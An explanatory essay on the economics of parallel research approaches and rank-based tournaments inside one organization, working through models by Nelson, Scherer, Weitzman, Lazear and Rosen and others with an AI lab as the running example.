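# Parallel research efforts and internal tournaments: what economics says about rival teams inside one organization

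## Why an organization might set several teams on one problem

Organizations often set their own units against one another. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competition From the Inside Out* describes departments competing for budget, research teams competing to design the next product by different technical methods, and individuals competing for promotion. Management scholars call this intrafirm competition. In one form, two development groups work on the same technological problem, which *Intrafirm Competition and Charter Evolution in the Multibusiness Firm* describes as common in large organizations.

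Suppose the director of an AI lab wants to halve the cost of running a language model without making its answers worse, and has the budget for twenty researchers. They could form one team, or two teams of ten with a reward for whichever succeeds first. The lab needs only one solution, so splitting them means throwing some of the work away. The two reasons to consider it anyway concern information and incentives, and either could hold without the other.

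### Rivals as a source of information

The researchers might train a smaller model to imitate the large one, or they might keep the large model and store its numbers less precisely. Each is an approach, meaning one of possibly several technical routes to a goal. If nobody can tell in advance which approach will work, trying both can raise the chance of success even if nobody works harder.

A lab follows a parallel strategy if it works on the smaller model and number storage at the same time, when success with either would be enough. It follows a series, or sequential, strategy if it tries the smaller model first and turns to number storage only if the first attempt disappoints. Abernathy and Rosenbloom drew this distinction in the late 1960s in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*,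 quotes them as saying that a parallel strategy lets the manager choose later and with better information, and provides some insurance against outright failure.

The American atomic bomb project is the usual example. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the authorities at first backed five ways of producing fissionable material, at an expected cost of about $100 million each, and that the order in which the five seemed most promising changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but within a year it had proved intractable and the authorities had cancelled its production plant.

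Suppose that a team of twenty has a 40% chance of success with either of two approaches. If the director split it into two teams of ten, each with the same 40% chance, and the approaches succeeded or failed independently, both teams would fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so at least one would succeed 64% of the time. This rise in the expected best result from more independent attempts is called the parallel-path effect, and it doesn't depend on rivalry making anyone work harder. Ten people are presumably less likely to succeed than twenty, but the split still breaks even if each small team has about a 22.5% chance, because 1 − 0.775² is roughly 0.40.

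The gain disappears if both teams choose the smaller model and that approach has a flaw no team could overcome. A team duplicates effort when it works on an approach another team is already covering and adds little to the chance of success. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) includes the same warning in its instructions to an AI agent that manages other agents, describing two workers on one idea as "one bet at double the price". Even a different approach can be unnecessary. Marschak (1962), in *Strategy and Organization in a System Development Project*, considered parallel approaches unnecessary where engineers already had a straightforward, predictable way to meet the requirement, because there was no uncertainty to hedge against.

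### Rivals as a spur to effort

A second team may be worth having even when the right approach is obvious and the organization doesn't need several teams to find it. When a single team reports slow progress, the director cannot easily tell whether the problem is hard or the team is not working hard. With two teams on the same problem, the director can compare their progress, and people who expect to be compared may work harder.

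A tournament, or contest, attaches a reward to that comparison, so what a person or team gets depends on rank against rivals and not on absolute output. In tennis, for example, the winner's prize money is the same after a close match as after a rout. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. In an AI lab, the prize may be money, a promotion, or compute, the processor time that teams need for experiments and training. If the winning team gets 800 processors for its next project and the losing team gets 200, the spread is 600 processors. Rank never reflects effort alone, because measured performance also contains noise, which comes from luck or measurement error. For example, one team's test may have contained easier questions.

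A team can also raise its rank in ways the director doesn't want. Corner-cutting is raising measured performance or speed by skipping work that the organization values but measures poorly. For example, a team might report its cheaper model a month early because it skipped the safety tests. Sabotage is lowering a rival's measured performance. By this definition, a team commits sabotage if it finds a bug in code both teams use, fixes only its own copy and doesn't tell the other team.

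The director would organize the teams differently depending on whether the purpose is to gather information or to compare the teams fairly. To gather information, the teams should take different approaches and share what they find, but this makes them harder to rank, since one team may have been given a harder approach. For a fair comparison, the teams should do the same task under the same test, but then a team that helps its rival lowers its own odds of winning. A single arrangement probably can't give the full benefit of both.

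An organization can learn from parallel approaches without making its teams rivals or ranking them. Marschak studied how Bell Telephone Laboratories developed a microwave relay system, a chain of radio towers that carried telephone calls and television. In 1949 the laboratory had two candidates for the amplifier, a new device called the traveling wave tube and a modified version of an older triode. It kept a small effort going on the triode until opinion settled on the new tube. Later, the group responsible for each component could explore several approaches, at once or one after another, while two or three executives oversaw the whole project.

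### Where the two literatures came from

The economics of parallel research began at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization largely funded by the US Air Force. RAND's core work was systems analysis, which tried to calculate the best design for a whole weapon system or campaign in advance. Parts of the Air Force wanted to go further and acquire production equipment while a weapon was still being designed. Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, describes how a few RAND economists came to doubt that anyone could plan technology so closely. Under Burton Klein, they began collecting histories of actual projects. Klein, Meckling and Mesthene (1958), in *Military Research and Development Policies*, covered many of the postwar fighters and bombers, most of the engines and all of the bombing-navigation systems.

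*The Decision Making Problem in Development* (Klein 1962), which drew on about fifty case studies, found that plans for new weapons held up poorly during development. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines than planned, five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three took on quite different military roles. Only one kept both its original technology and its original role. In a larger group of 24 weapon systems, three kept their first choice of engine. Klein admitted that the cases were not a statistical sample, since finding out what a single project had cost could take months.

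Uncertainty justifies a second project only if a manager can learn about a design without paying for its whole development. Otherwise, the manager may as well back the best guess. Klein argued that such early learning is usually possible. A test of a preliminary jet engine cost perhaps $5 million to $15 million and allowed much better predictions than a design study, whereas full development could cost more than $150 million. A manager could therefore start several engines, test them early and drop most of them. Nelson's *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) turned this reasoning into a mathematical model in which parallel projects were more worthwhile when the advance sought was large, the best alternative was unclear and prototypes were cheap relative to the finished system.

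The advice went against popular opinion after the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites, when many Americans wanted stricter central control of military research and an end to "wasteful duplication" between the services. Hounshell recounts that Klein attacked that view in *Fortune* in 1958. According to Lenfle, Nelson answered the charge of waste by arguing that teams working on different designs are not duplicating each other.

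Frederic Scherer, then working on a Harvard study of weapons programmes, was less persuaded. In a comment published with Klein's paper, he guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical trouble explained less than 30% of the departures from planned time and cost in the Harvard cases. He attributed the rest to human causes, namely changes of priority, shortages of money and estimates meant to sell a programme. One fighter went through four engines, and it lost the first because a more urgent aircraft had priority for it. Klein replied that the right decisions usually look clear in retrospect, but that this does not help someone who has to decide beforehand.

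A spare engine is useful whatever the reason for losing the first, so this part of the dispute weakens the case for parallel work less than it might seem to. Scherer's complaint about talent is harder to answer. Running several projects spreads the few best engineers thinly, and the lab director with twenty researchers has the same problem if three of them are much better than the others. Scherer had also seen managers break down when they had too many options.

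Scherer also noticed that competition can raise or lower competitors' effort. A contractor might put its best people on a contested project, or it might judge its chance of winning too poor and assign them elsewhere. Economists now use the term "discouragement effect" for the fall in effort that occurs when more or stronger rivals lower a competitor's chance of winning. Competition's effect on effort was a minor topic in the early work on parallel projects. Abernathy and Rosenbloom mentioned the stimulus of competition only as something the manager might "perhaps" gain indirectly.

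A full theory of effort under rivalry came from labour economics. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen 1979, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1981) took up a puzzle about executive pay. A vice-president who becomes president may see his salary triple in a day, though his skills have not tripled. Lazear and Rosen explained the president's salary as a prize that motivates all the people lower down who hope to win it. An employer who pays this way needs to know only who did better, which is often easier to find out than how much each person produced.

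Lazear and Rosen's model differs considerably from the case of two research teams in a lab. It concerns individuals who invest in skill before they compete, without communicating or colluding. Each worker's output is skill plus luck, and Lazear and Rosen explicitly set aside the case in which workers can also choose how risky their output will be. Choosing a technical approach is largely a choice about risk. The first tournament theory therefore dealt with effort but left out the choice of approach, which the RAND economists had addressed in a theory of what to fund that included little about effort.

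### One owner, several teams

Companies that race each other also try approaches in parallel and duplicate work, and much of the public argument about AI concerns such races. Common ownership changes the problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several labs in which faster research adds to a hazard they share. Each of the N labs counts only its own share, 1/N, of the hazard its speed adds, but it keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier and improves its odds of taking the prize from the others. The labs therefore go faster than they would if they agreed on a common level of research to maximize their total payoff.

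If we ignore outside competitors, an owner of both teams is in roughly the same position as that coordinated industry. The owner pays for all the duplicated work, bears all the harm that haste does to the organization, and gains nothing when one team merely beats the other to a result.

An organization has powers over its own teams that no company has over a competitor. Its director sets the prize and can decide whether the losing team gets nothing, gets nearly as much as the winner, or joins the winner's project. The director can look at both teams' work in progress and pass useful results from one to the other. The director can also stop either team at any time and move its people to other work.

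These powers are weaker in practice than they sound, because the owner bears the costs and the team members mostly do not. A team leader who wants the promotion has much the same reason to hurry as an independent company would, and about as little reason to worry about harm to others. A badly chosen prize can therefore recreate, within the organization, the race that common ownership was supposed to remove.

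Seeing both teams' work also takes effort. At Bell Laboratories, executives were easy to reach and information moved freely between most groups, but Marschak found that specialist departments serving several projects communicated less readily with the relay project. He suspected that their members sometimes cared more about perfecting their own devices than about making the system work. This happened even though the groups were not competing and nobody could lose a prize by sharing information.

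In a survey of more than 150 companies reported in MIT Sloan Management Review, those that found internal competition harder to manage than external competition had 32% lower revenue growth over five years than those that found the reverse. The figure is hard to interpret, because trouble at a company may well cause infighting.

For the director with twenty researchers, the decision depends on whether rivalry between teams speeds up the work and how much of their effort they duplicate. It also depends on whether the contest leads them to cut corners, so that the lab gets its cheaper model sooner but knows less about whether it is safe to use.

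## When funding a second approach pays: models of parallel research

Nelson illustrated his model with an air force that needs one new fighter aircraft. In the 1961 version, which Scherer sets out in detail, the air force cannot tell from drawings whether a design is good, so it has to build and fly a prototype, which costs $10 million and takes 20 months. Each design has a 40% chance of being good. Finishing a good design costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months. A poor design can also be finished, but that costs $100 million and takes 50 months.

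If the air force builds one prototype, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. The expected time is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months.

Suppose instead that it builds prototypes of two different designs at once and finishes a good one if it has one. Both turn out poor with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost is then 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million, and the expected time is 20 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.36 × 50) = 50.8 months. The second prototype saves time and money. It costs $10 million but cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60% to 36%. A poor design costs $50 million more to finish, so the average saving is 0.24 × 50 = $12 million.

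A third prototype cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 36% to 21.6%. That saves $7.2 million on average, which is less than the prototype costs, so the expected total cost rises to $90.8 million. The expected time falls to 46.5 months. Whether the third prototype is worth building depends on how much the air force would pay to finish sooner, which Nelson supposed was $1 million for each month saved.

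| Prototypes built at once | Chance of a good design | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost plus $1 million a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| 2 | 64% | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| 3 | 78% | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 87% | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| 5 | 92% | 103.9 | 42.3 | 146.2 |

At that price, three prototypes are best. The third adds $2.8 million to the cost and saves 4.3 months, while the fourth adds $5.7 million and saves only 2.6 months.

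Scherer objected to pricing delay separately from the project's benefits. An organization that finishes late loses the benefits it would have had in the meantime, so the cost of a month's delay depends on what the finished project is worth per month, which a lab director can often estimate. If the cheaper language model would save the lab $5 million a month, each month of delay costs about $5 million. With Nelson's other figures, the best number of prototypes to build at once would then be five.

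### One design after another

Nelson's comparison leaves out a plan that most managers would consider, which is to build one prototype and start on a second design only if the first turns out poor. Scherer worked out this series strategy for up to three prototypes, with the air force finishing the third design even if it is poor. The air force always builds the first prototype, and it builds the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.36, for an average of 1.96 prototypes at $19.6 million. It finds a good design with probability 0.784, so finishing costs (0.784 × 50) + (0.216 × 100) = $60.8 million on average. The expected total of $80.4 million is lower than for any of the parallel plans, but the expected time is 65.7 months.

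Building the same three prototypes at once gives the same chance of a good design and finishes 19.2 months sooner. It costs $10.4 million more because the air force pays for about one prototype that it turns out not to need.

Scherer's figures imply how much a month must be worth before the air force should switch from series to parallel development, though he does not calculate it himself. Two prototypes at once cost $7.6 million more than three in turn and save 14.9 months, so they are the better choice if a month is worth more than about $0.51 million. Above about $0.65 million a month, three at once are better still, so two at once are best only in the narrow range between those values.

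Even that range depends on the air force stopping after three designs. If it could keep trying until it found a good one, it would need 2.5 prototypes on average and expect to spend $75 million over 70 months. That plan would be best up to about $0.67 million a month, three at once would be best just above that, and two at once would never be best.

The air force can also combine the strategies by building two prototypes at once and, only if both are poor, building two more before settling for a poor design. On Nelson's figures this costs $83.7 million and takes 51.1 months, which is $4.3 million less and about nine days longer than stopping after the first pair. If a month is worth $1 million, the total is $134.8 million, compared with $137.3 million for building three at once. Three was the right answer among the plans Nelson compared, but a manager who can start again after seeing the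 first results needs fewer prototypes at the outset.

Scherer found a similar pattern in a larger calculation, meant to resemble the early screening of drug molecules. Each attempt costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success. A success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25, and the firm discounts future money at 6% a year. Scherer calculated the most profitable number of attempts for a firm that runs them all in one year, and for one that spreads them over two, three or four years and stops after a success. The third column below, derived from his figures, shows the average number of attempts the firm ends up running.

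| Yearly rounds | Attempts planned | Attempts run on average | Chance of success | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 | 66% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 174 | 123 | 83% | 1.42 |
| 3 | 222 | 126 | 89% | 1.70 |
| 4 | 264 | 127 | 93% | 1.92 |

With two rounds instead of one, the chance of success rises by 16 percentage points, but the firm runs only about 15 more attempts on average, because it often succeeds in the first year and cancels the rest. Scherer found that profit rose substantially between one round and two and changed little after that. The option to stop is valuable even when a failed attempt teaches the firm nothing about the next one.

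### How many approaches to fund

Suppose an organization needs only one success, worth V, and each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. If the organization runs all its attempts at once, the nth one matters only if the other n − 1 fail. Its expected value is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹V, and the organization should keep adding attempts as long as this exceeds c.

A larger V always justifies at least as many attempts. Scherer concludes that lower odds of success also justify more attempts, but this holds only up to a point. Suppose a success is worth $20 million and each attempt costs $1 million. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the best number is two, since a third would rarely matter. At 40% the best number is five, and at 10% it is seven. At 6% it drops back to three, and below 5% no attempt is worth its cost. A director who wants to try many versions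 of a long shot may be right, but needs to check that a single version would be worth trying.

The formula overstates the gain if an extra team draws the best people away from the original one, because p then falls for both.

### When results differ in quality

A fighter design in Nelson's example is either good or poor, but research results usually vary by degree. One way of shrinking a language model might cut the running cost by 10% and another by 70%, and the lab will use whichever does best. Nelson also considered this case, suggesting that it might even pay to develop several systems completely, test them, and produce only the one with the best combination of performance and cost.

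The value of several attempts is then the expected value of the best one. If F(x) is the chance that a single attempt scores x or less, the chance that n independent attempts all score x or less is F(x)ⁿ. When scores cannot fall below zero, the expected best is the area under 1 − F(x)ⁿ. How fast it grows with n depends mostly on how likely very good results are, which is the upper tail of the distribution. The table compares three standard distributions, each with an average of 1 for a single attempt.

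| Distribution of results | Best of 1 | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every result from zero up to a ceiling is equally likely | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| Exponential: no ceiling, but very good results quickly become rare | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| Pareto: a result twice as good is only a quarter as likely | 1.00 | 1.33 | 2.84 | 8.87 |

If results have a ceiling, ten attempts get close to it and another ninety add almost nothing, but if results follow a Pareto distribution, which has a thick upper tail, those ninety roughly triple the expected best result. Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, applied this idea to product development. In their model, a firm pays to test several product concepts and develops the most profitable one. The best number of tests depends on how widely profits vary, how thick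 the upper tail is and what each test costs.

The table also shows that the tail of the distribution hardly matters when there are only two attempts, since the second adds as much under the uniform distribution as under the Pareto. A lab can therefore mostly ignore the chance of a spectacular result when choosing between one team and two, but not when running hundreds of cheap experiments.

Profits from innovation do seem to have a thick upper tail. Scherer reports that the most profitable 10% of innovations earned between 48% and 93% of all the profit in the samples he reviewed. To see what this implies, he simulated research as throwing darts at random at a board with 100 cells, each with a different payoff, most of them small and a few enormous. He repeated this with 40 different boards.

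The results varied so much that they are hard to use. The average payoff was $7,032, so a dart that cost $8,000 should have lost money on average. Yet when Scherer threw twenty darts per board at that price, his net gain averaged $80,650. He attributed the odd results at high prices to luck. If 40 simulated boards are too few to show whether a strategy makes money, an organization that has run six or seven projects will learn very little from them about whether parallel work is profitable.

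Scherer's dartboard counts the payoff of every cell that a dart hits, which suits a firm that can sell several products. This makes parallel work more attractive than it is when one success is enough. A lab may be between these cases. If both of its approaches work, it could train the smaller model and also store that model's numbers less precisely, which would save more than either method alone.

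An organization that tries approaches one at a time must also choose the order, and the approach worth most on its own is not always the best one to try first. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, gives the example of a research department that wants a cheaper way to make a product. A technology called alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Another technology, omega, costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. If the department could develop only one technology, alpha would be worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. But when the department can try both, starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha (56.3 versus 55.9).

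Omega should go first because if it saves 240, the department never has to pay for alpha, and if it fails, alpha is still available.

Weitzman's general rule gives each approach a reservation price, the guaranteed reward that would leave the department indifferent between taking it and paying to try the approach. Ignoring interest, the reservation price z solves c = E[max(x − z, 0)], where c is the cost of trying the approach and x is its uncertain payoff. The department tries the approach with the highest reservation price first, and stops when its best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining approach. With interest included, the prices are 58.0 for omega and 55.8 for alpha, so it tries omega first. Outcomes below z drop out of the formula, so a high chance of total failure doesn't count against an approach as it would in a calculation of average value. If every success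 is worth the same, the rule reduces to trying the approach with the highest chance of success per dollar.

Weitzman's rule allows only one approach at a time and assumes that the result of one reveals nothing about another. Weitzman listed both among the model's unrealistic assumptions. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, relaxed the second assumption and showed that reservation prices still give the best order in which to try approaches for a large class of learning rules. But the rule does not determine how many teams a director should run at once.

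### When teams choose the same approach

The calculations so far assume that each new attempt differs from the others. Teams that choose for themselves will often overlap, even if they choose at random. Suppose there are N directions, only one of which works, and each of N teams independently picks one at random. One team misses the good direction with probability 1 − 1/N, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ. This is 25% for two teams, 33% for five and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. If a coordinator gave each team a different direction, one team would always have the direction that works.

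*MELD* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this calculation in an appendix to explain the design of its software, in which one AI model assigns research directions to several others. With two agents, the chance of finding the good direction is 3/4 if they choose independently and 1 if the coordinator assigns them different directions. Coordination makes neither agent a better researcher, since each alone still has a 1/2 chance, and the team runs no more experiments.

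When Scherer threw 100 darts at a dartboard with 100 cells, about 36 landed on a cell he had already hit, close to the 36.6 that the formula predicts.

This example makes coordination look better than it usually is, because the coordinator has a complete list of directions and knows that one of them works. A real director might leave the right direction off the list. On the other hand, the formula assumes that teams without a coordinator choose at random. Real teams read the same papers and tend to like the same ideas, so they may overlap more than the formula suggests.

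Approaches can also overlap partially. Two methods for making a model cheaper might depend on the same assumption about which parts of the model matter, and both fail if it is false. Suppose each of two approaches succeeds with probability p and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, where 0 means they are independent and 1 means they always succeed or fail together. The chance that at least one succeeds is p + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p). If p is 40%, that chance is 64% for independent approaches, 52% for a correlation of 0.5 and 40% for a correlation of 1.

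Nelson's result depends on how strongly the quality of his two fighter designs is correlated. With a correlation of ρ, building both prototypes would cost 88 + 12ρ million dollars, compared with 90 million for one, so the saving would vanish at a correlation of about 0.17. If a month were worth $1 million, the second prototype would still be worth building up to a correlation of about 0.48. Two designs by engineers with the same training and the same wind-tunnel data could plausibly be more correlated than that.

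Rivalry can push teams toward the same approach even when each knows what the other is doing. Suppose the smaller model has a 50% chance of working and the new method of storing numbers has a 30% chance. These chances are independent and don't depend on which team tries the approach. The lab's chance of success is 50% if both teams work on the smaller model and 65% (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) if each team takes a different approach. The lab offers a prize for success, which the teams share equally if both succeed.

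If both teams work on the smaller model, each expects to receive 0.25 of the prize. A team that switched to number storage would win the whole prize with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and half of it with the same probability, so it would expect 0.225. It therefore stays with the smaller model, even though switching would raise the lab's chance of success by 15 percentage points. Switching would mainly benefit the other team, whose expected share would rise from 0.25 to 0.425 because it would no longer share the prize every time its approach worked.

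Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, show that this happens under fairly general conditions. In their model, two firms each choose a research project, and the more similar the projects are, the more correlated their results. To differ more from its rival, a firm has to choose a more unusual project, which costs more or is less likely to work. Society benefits only from the better of the two results, but the winner takes the whole reward. When a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in cases where the firm fails. Society benefits from this but the firm doesn't, so the firms choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin apply the conclusion to academics as well, who in their view "work on projects which are far too similar".

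Some evidence fits this. The sociologist Robert Merton documented many cases in which scientists made the same discovery independently. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that such cases do not prove the overlap is excessive, because even an ideal set of projects would sometimes lead to the same discovery twice. They also note that historians seldom record failures, so the known cases understate how often scientists duplicated each other's work.

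The same model predicts two other distortions when the projects' results are independent. Each firm spends too much, because it counts the whole prize as a gain when it overtakes a rival that was about to succeed anyway. Each may also take too much risk. If a rival's results range evenly from 4 to 5, a firm whose results range evenly from 3 to 6 can beat even the rival's best, though its average is no higher. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* reaches the related conclusion that uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms may duplicate more than is justified.

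These models concern separate companies, but a prize can have the same effect on two teams in one lab. The director could tell one team to work on number storage, but that team would then expect 0.225 of the prize, while its rival would expect 0.425.

### What failure teaches

An organization has more reason to wait for the result of one attempt before starting another if a failure provides useful information. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) models an engineer who has several candidate designs and knows that exactly one is the best. Each test reveals whether a design is the best one, so ruling out a design makes each of the others more likely to be the best. Each test costs money, and so does the delay caused by each round of tests. The engineer decides how many designs to test in each round, beginning with the most promising.

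Suppose ten designs are equally likely to be the right one, and a test and a round of delay each cost one unit. Testing all ten at once takes ten tests and one round, which costs 11. Testing them one at a time takes 5.5 tests and 5.5 rounds on average, which also costs 11. The rule Loch and colleagues derive is to test four, then three, then two, then one, stopping at success. This costs 8.5 on average, so a mixed plan again costs less than either extreme.

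Scherer found the opposite pattern in a related problem. A manager had six periods to reach a 95% chance of success, using independent projects that each had a 5% chance. The cheapest schedule was 6 projects in the first period, then 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17. The manager starts small because succeeding late loses nothing, as long as it is before the deadline, and an early success makes the later projects unnecessary. The engineer loses money with every round of delay, which justifies a large first batch. Whether an organization should begin with many teams or few therefore depends on whether it only has to meet a deadline or loses money with each month of delay.

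In the model, cheaper experiments also do not always favour parallel work, because technology can make experiments faster as well as cheaper. When new equipment made drug compounds much cheaper to test, companies went from testing five or ten at a time to testing hundreds or thousands. Car makers, however, can now simulate a prototype on a computer almost immediately, so they lose little by waiting for one result before designing the next test. Loch and colleagues call this "fast-sequential" search. If experiments cost the same, an AI lab whose experiments take an hour has less reason to run ten approaches at once than a lab whose experiments take three months.

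The effect of unreliable tests is less clear. In a 1999 working paper, Loch and colleagues conclude that noisy tests favour parallel work, because each test rules out less and the engineer needs more rounds to be confident, each of which adds delay. But in the abstract of the version published in 2001, they state that noisy tests make parallel strategies less attractive.

Teams that work at the same time can learn from each other before either has finished. Scherer found that this strengthens the case for parallel work, and that it might even make a parallel plan cheaper than one that relies too heavily on trying approaches one after another. For the director with twenty researchers, splitting the team broke even when each half had about a 22.5% chance of success. If each half has a 20% chance working separately but 25% when the two exchange results, the exchange makes splitting worthwhile,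 because the chance that at least one half succeeds is then 44%, compared with 40% for a single team.

But teams that talk to each other may also come to think alike. In this example, splitting loses its advantage once the correlation between the two teams' outcomes exceeds 0.2. The director would want the teams to share tools, measurements and news of what has failed, without persuading each other that one approach is right.

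### A bad idea or a hard problem

A team that has worked for a year without success may have chosen a bad approach, or it may have chosen a good approach to a problem that takes five years. These models leave out that ambiguity. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, studies a researcher who faces it. The researcher can pay a fixed cost to come up with a new approach, which may be valid or flawed. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. Effort on a valid one succeeds at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy, but the researcher doesn't know whether the problem is easy or hard.

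If the researcher knew how hard the problem was, the best plan would be to work on one approach for a set amount of time, drop it for good, and start another (a pure series strategy). Wu shows that when the difficulty is unknown, the researcher should return to old approaches. The best plan is then to work on the first approach for a while, then on a second until it has had as much effort as the first, then on both together before coming up with a third. The researcher should also persist longer with the existing approaches before each new one.

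The reason is that a failure on the second approach changes what the researcher should believe about the first. Suppose that each approach has a 50% chance of being valid and that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. A year's work on a valid approach succeeds with probability 90% if the problem is easy and 30% if it is hard. After a year of failure on the first approach, the chance that it is valid falls from 50% to 29%. After a year of failure on a different approach, that chance rises to 32%, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and a valid approach to a hard problem could easily fail for a year. The second failure also lowers a fresh approach's chance of succeeding within a year, from 27% to 24%.

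So a lab that tries approaches in series should be able to restart the ones it has dropped. If it deletes the code and moves everyone to unrelated projects, it loses the option to go back, which becomes more valuable if the next approach fails too. Running two teams at once also keeps this option open, but costs much more than keeping good records.

Wu's model also gives a reason why teams left to themselves may try too few approaches. In one version, an investor funds an entrepreneur who receives only part of the value of a success. The entrepreneur then spends too long on each approach and starts new ones less often than would be best for the two of them together. Wu's remedy is to adjust the entrepreneur's share over time. If nobody learned anything about the problem's difficulty, the investor should offer a larger share for early success, to encourage trying more approaches at the start.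 As failures make both more pessimistic, the investor has a reason to raise the share again.

Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026), in *Optimal Project Management*, find that a manager who decides when to scrap a failing approach may do so too early or too late. The manager in their model can start again with a new approach, but cannot see how hard the team is working and has to pay it to make an effort. If a fresh start would put the project close to completion, the manager scraps approaches too readily, because starting again is a substitute for expensive effort. If a fresh start would leave a long way to go, the manager keeps a failing approach too long, because a new one would need a lot of that effort.

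## How rank-based rewards change effort: tournament models

Lazear and Rosen calculated how much effort people put in when their pay depends only on rank. Their model is about individual workers, but the mathematics also applies to a team deciding how hard to work.

Suppose an AI lab runs two language models and assigns each to a different team, which spends a year reducing the model's running cost. The lab benefits from both teams' savings. A team's saving, in percentage points, is its effort plus its luck, and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points. The team that saves more receives a bonus W, and the other receives a smaller bonus L.

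### Two equal rivals

The teams exert efforts x₁ and x₂, and effort x costs a team C(x). Team 1 wins if its lead in effort exceeds team 2's lead in luck. That lead in luck has distribution function G, so team 1 wins with probability G(x₁ − x₂), and its expected payoff is L + (W − L)G(x₁ − x₂) − C(x₁).

The team adds effort until the last unit costs as much as it brings in. One more unit raises its chance of winning by g(x₁ − x₂), where g is the density of the difference in luck, so it stops where C′(x₁) = (W − L)g(x₁ − x₂). The other team faces the same problem. If the teams are equally good they choose the same effort, the gap between them is zero, and the condition becomes

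C′(x) = (W − L)g(0).

The marginal cost of effort equals the prize spread times the density at zero, which measures how likely the contest is to be so close that a little more effort would change the winner. If luck is normally distributed, this density is 1/(2σ√π), where σ is the standard deviation of each team's luck. Here it is 0.0141, so one more point raises a team's chance of winning by about 1.4 percentage points. With a spread of $709,000, that point is worth about $10,000.

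A larger spread raises effort because winning is worth more. More noise lowers effort because the outcome depends more on luck. If the standard deviation doubled to 40 points and the spread stayed the same, an extra point would be worth only $5,000 to the team. For a given spread, the size of the bonuses affects only whether anyone wants to take part. Both teams work harder when the spread grows, but each still wins half the time.

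Now suppose each point saved is worth $10,000 to the lab. If the lab paid a team $10,000 per point, the team would work until the next point cost it $10,000. A tournament with a spread of $709,000 produces the same effort. If that effort is 40 points a team, the two teams' savings are worth $800,000, and a lab that paid out all of it would give about $754,000 to the winners and $46,000 to the losers. Lazear and Rosen compare this to paying each team the value of its average output and having both bet an equal sum on the result. If luck becomes more important, the lab can restore the incentive by widening the spread.

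Too little luck causes a different problem, which Nalebuff and Stiglitz analysed in *Prizes and incentives* (1983). Suppose the cost of each further point rises steadily from zero to $10,000 at the fortieth, so that 40 points cost a team $200,000. If the standard deviation of luck is only 10 points, a spread of $354,000 is enough to make the fortieth point worthwhile. But an even chance of winning that spread is worth only $177,000, less than the effort costs. A team would do better to stop work and accept last place, and its rival would then have little reason to work hard either. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the spread has to be twice as large, so an even chance of winning it is worth $354,000 and both teams keep working. A very accurate test can therefore make a tournament unstable, though the lab could then pay for measured output instead.

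### When to pay by rank

If the two schemes give the same effort, the lab may as well choose the one that is cheaper to run. Lazear and Rosen pointed out that firms usually pay salesmen for what they sell, which is easy to count, whereas executives, whose output is harder to measure, compete for promotion.

Ranking also has an advantage when something outside the teams' control affects them all. Suppose new chips cut the running cost of both teams' models by 30 points. A lab that pays $10,000 a point now owes each team an extra $300,000 for work the team did not do, while the ranking stays the same. In Nalebuff and Stiglitz's model, the shared shock changes how much a unit of effort produces. When conditions are good, contestants work harder for the same prizes, and nobody has to renegotiate the pay scheme. Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that contests were likely to be better than individual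 pay when this shared uncertainty was large.

Without shared shocks, comparing teams mostly adds a rival's luck to a team's own. Nalebuff and Stiglitz proved that if people dislike risk and their results are independent, the best scheme rewards each person only for their own output. That scheme may be complicated, but they also found that a simple two-person contest could do better than a fixed payment per unit of output, because a contest limits how much anyone can lose through bad luck.

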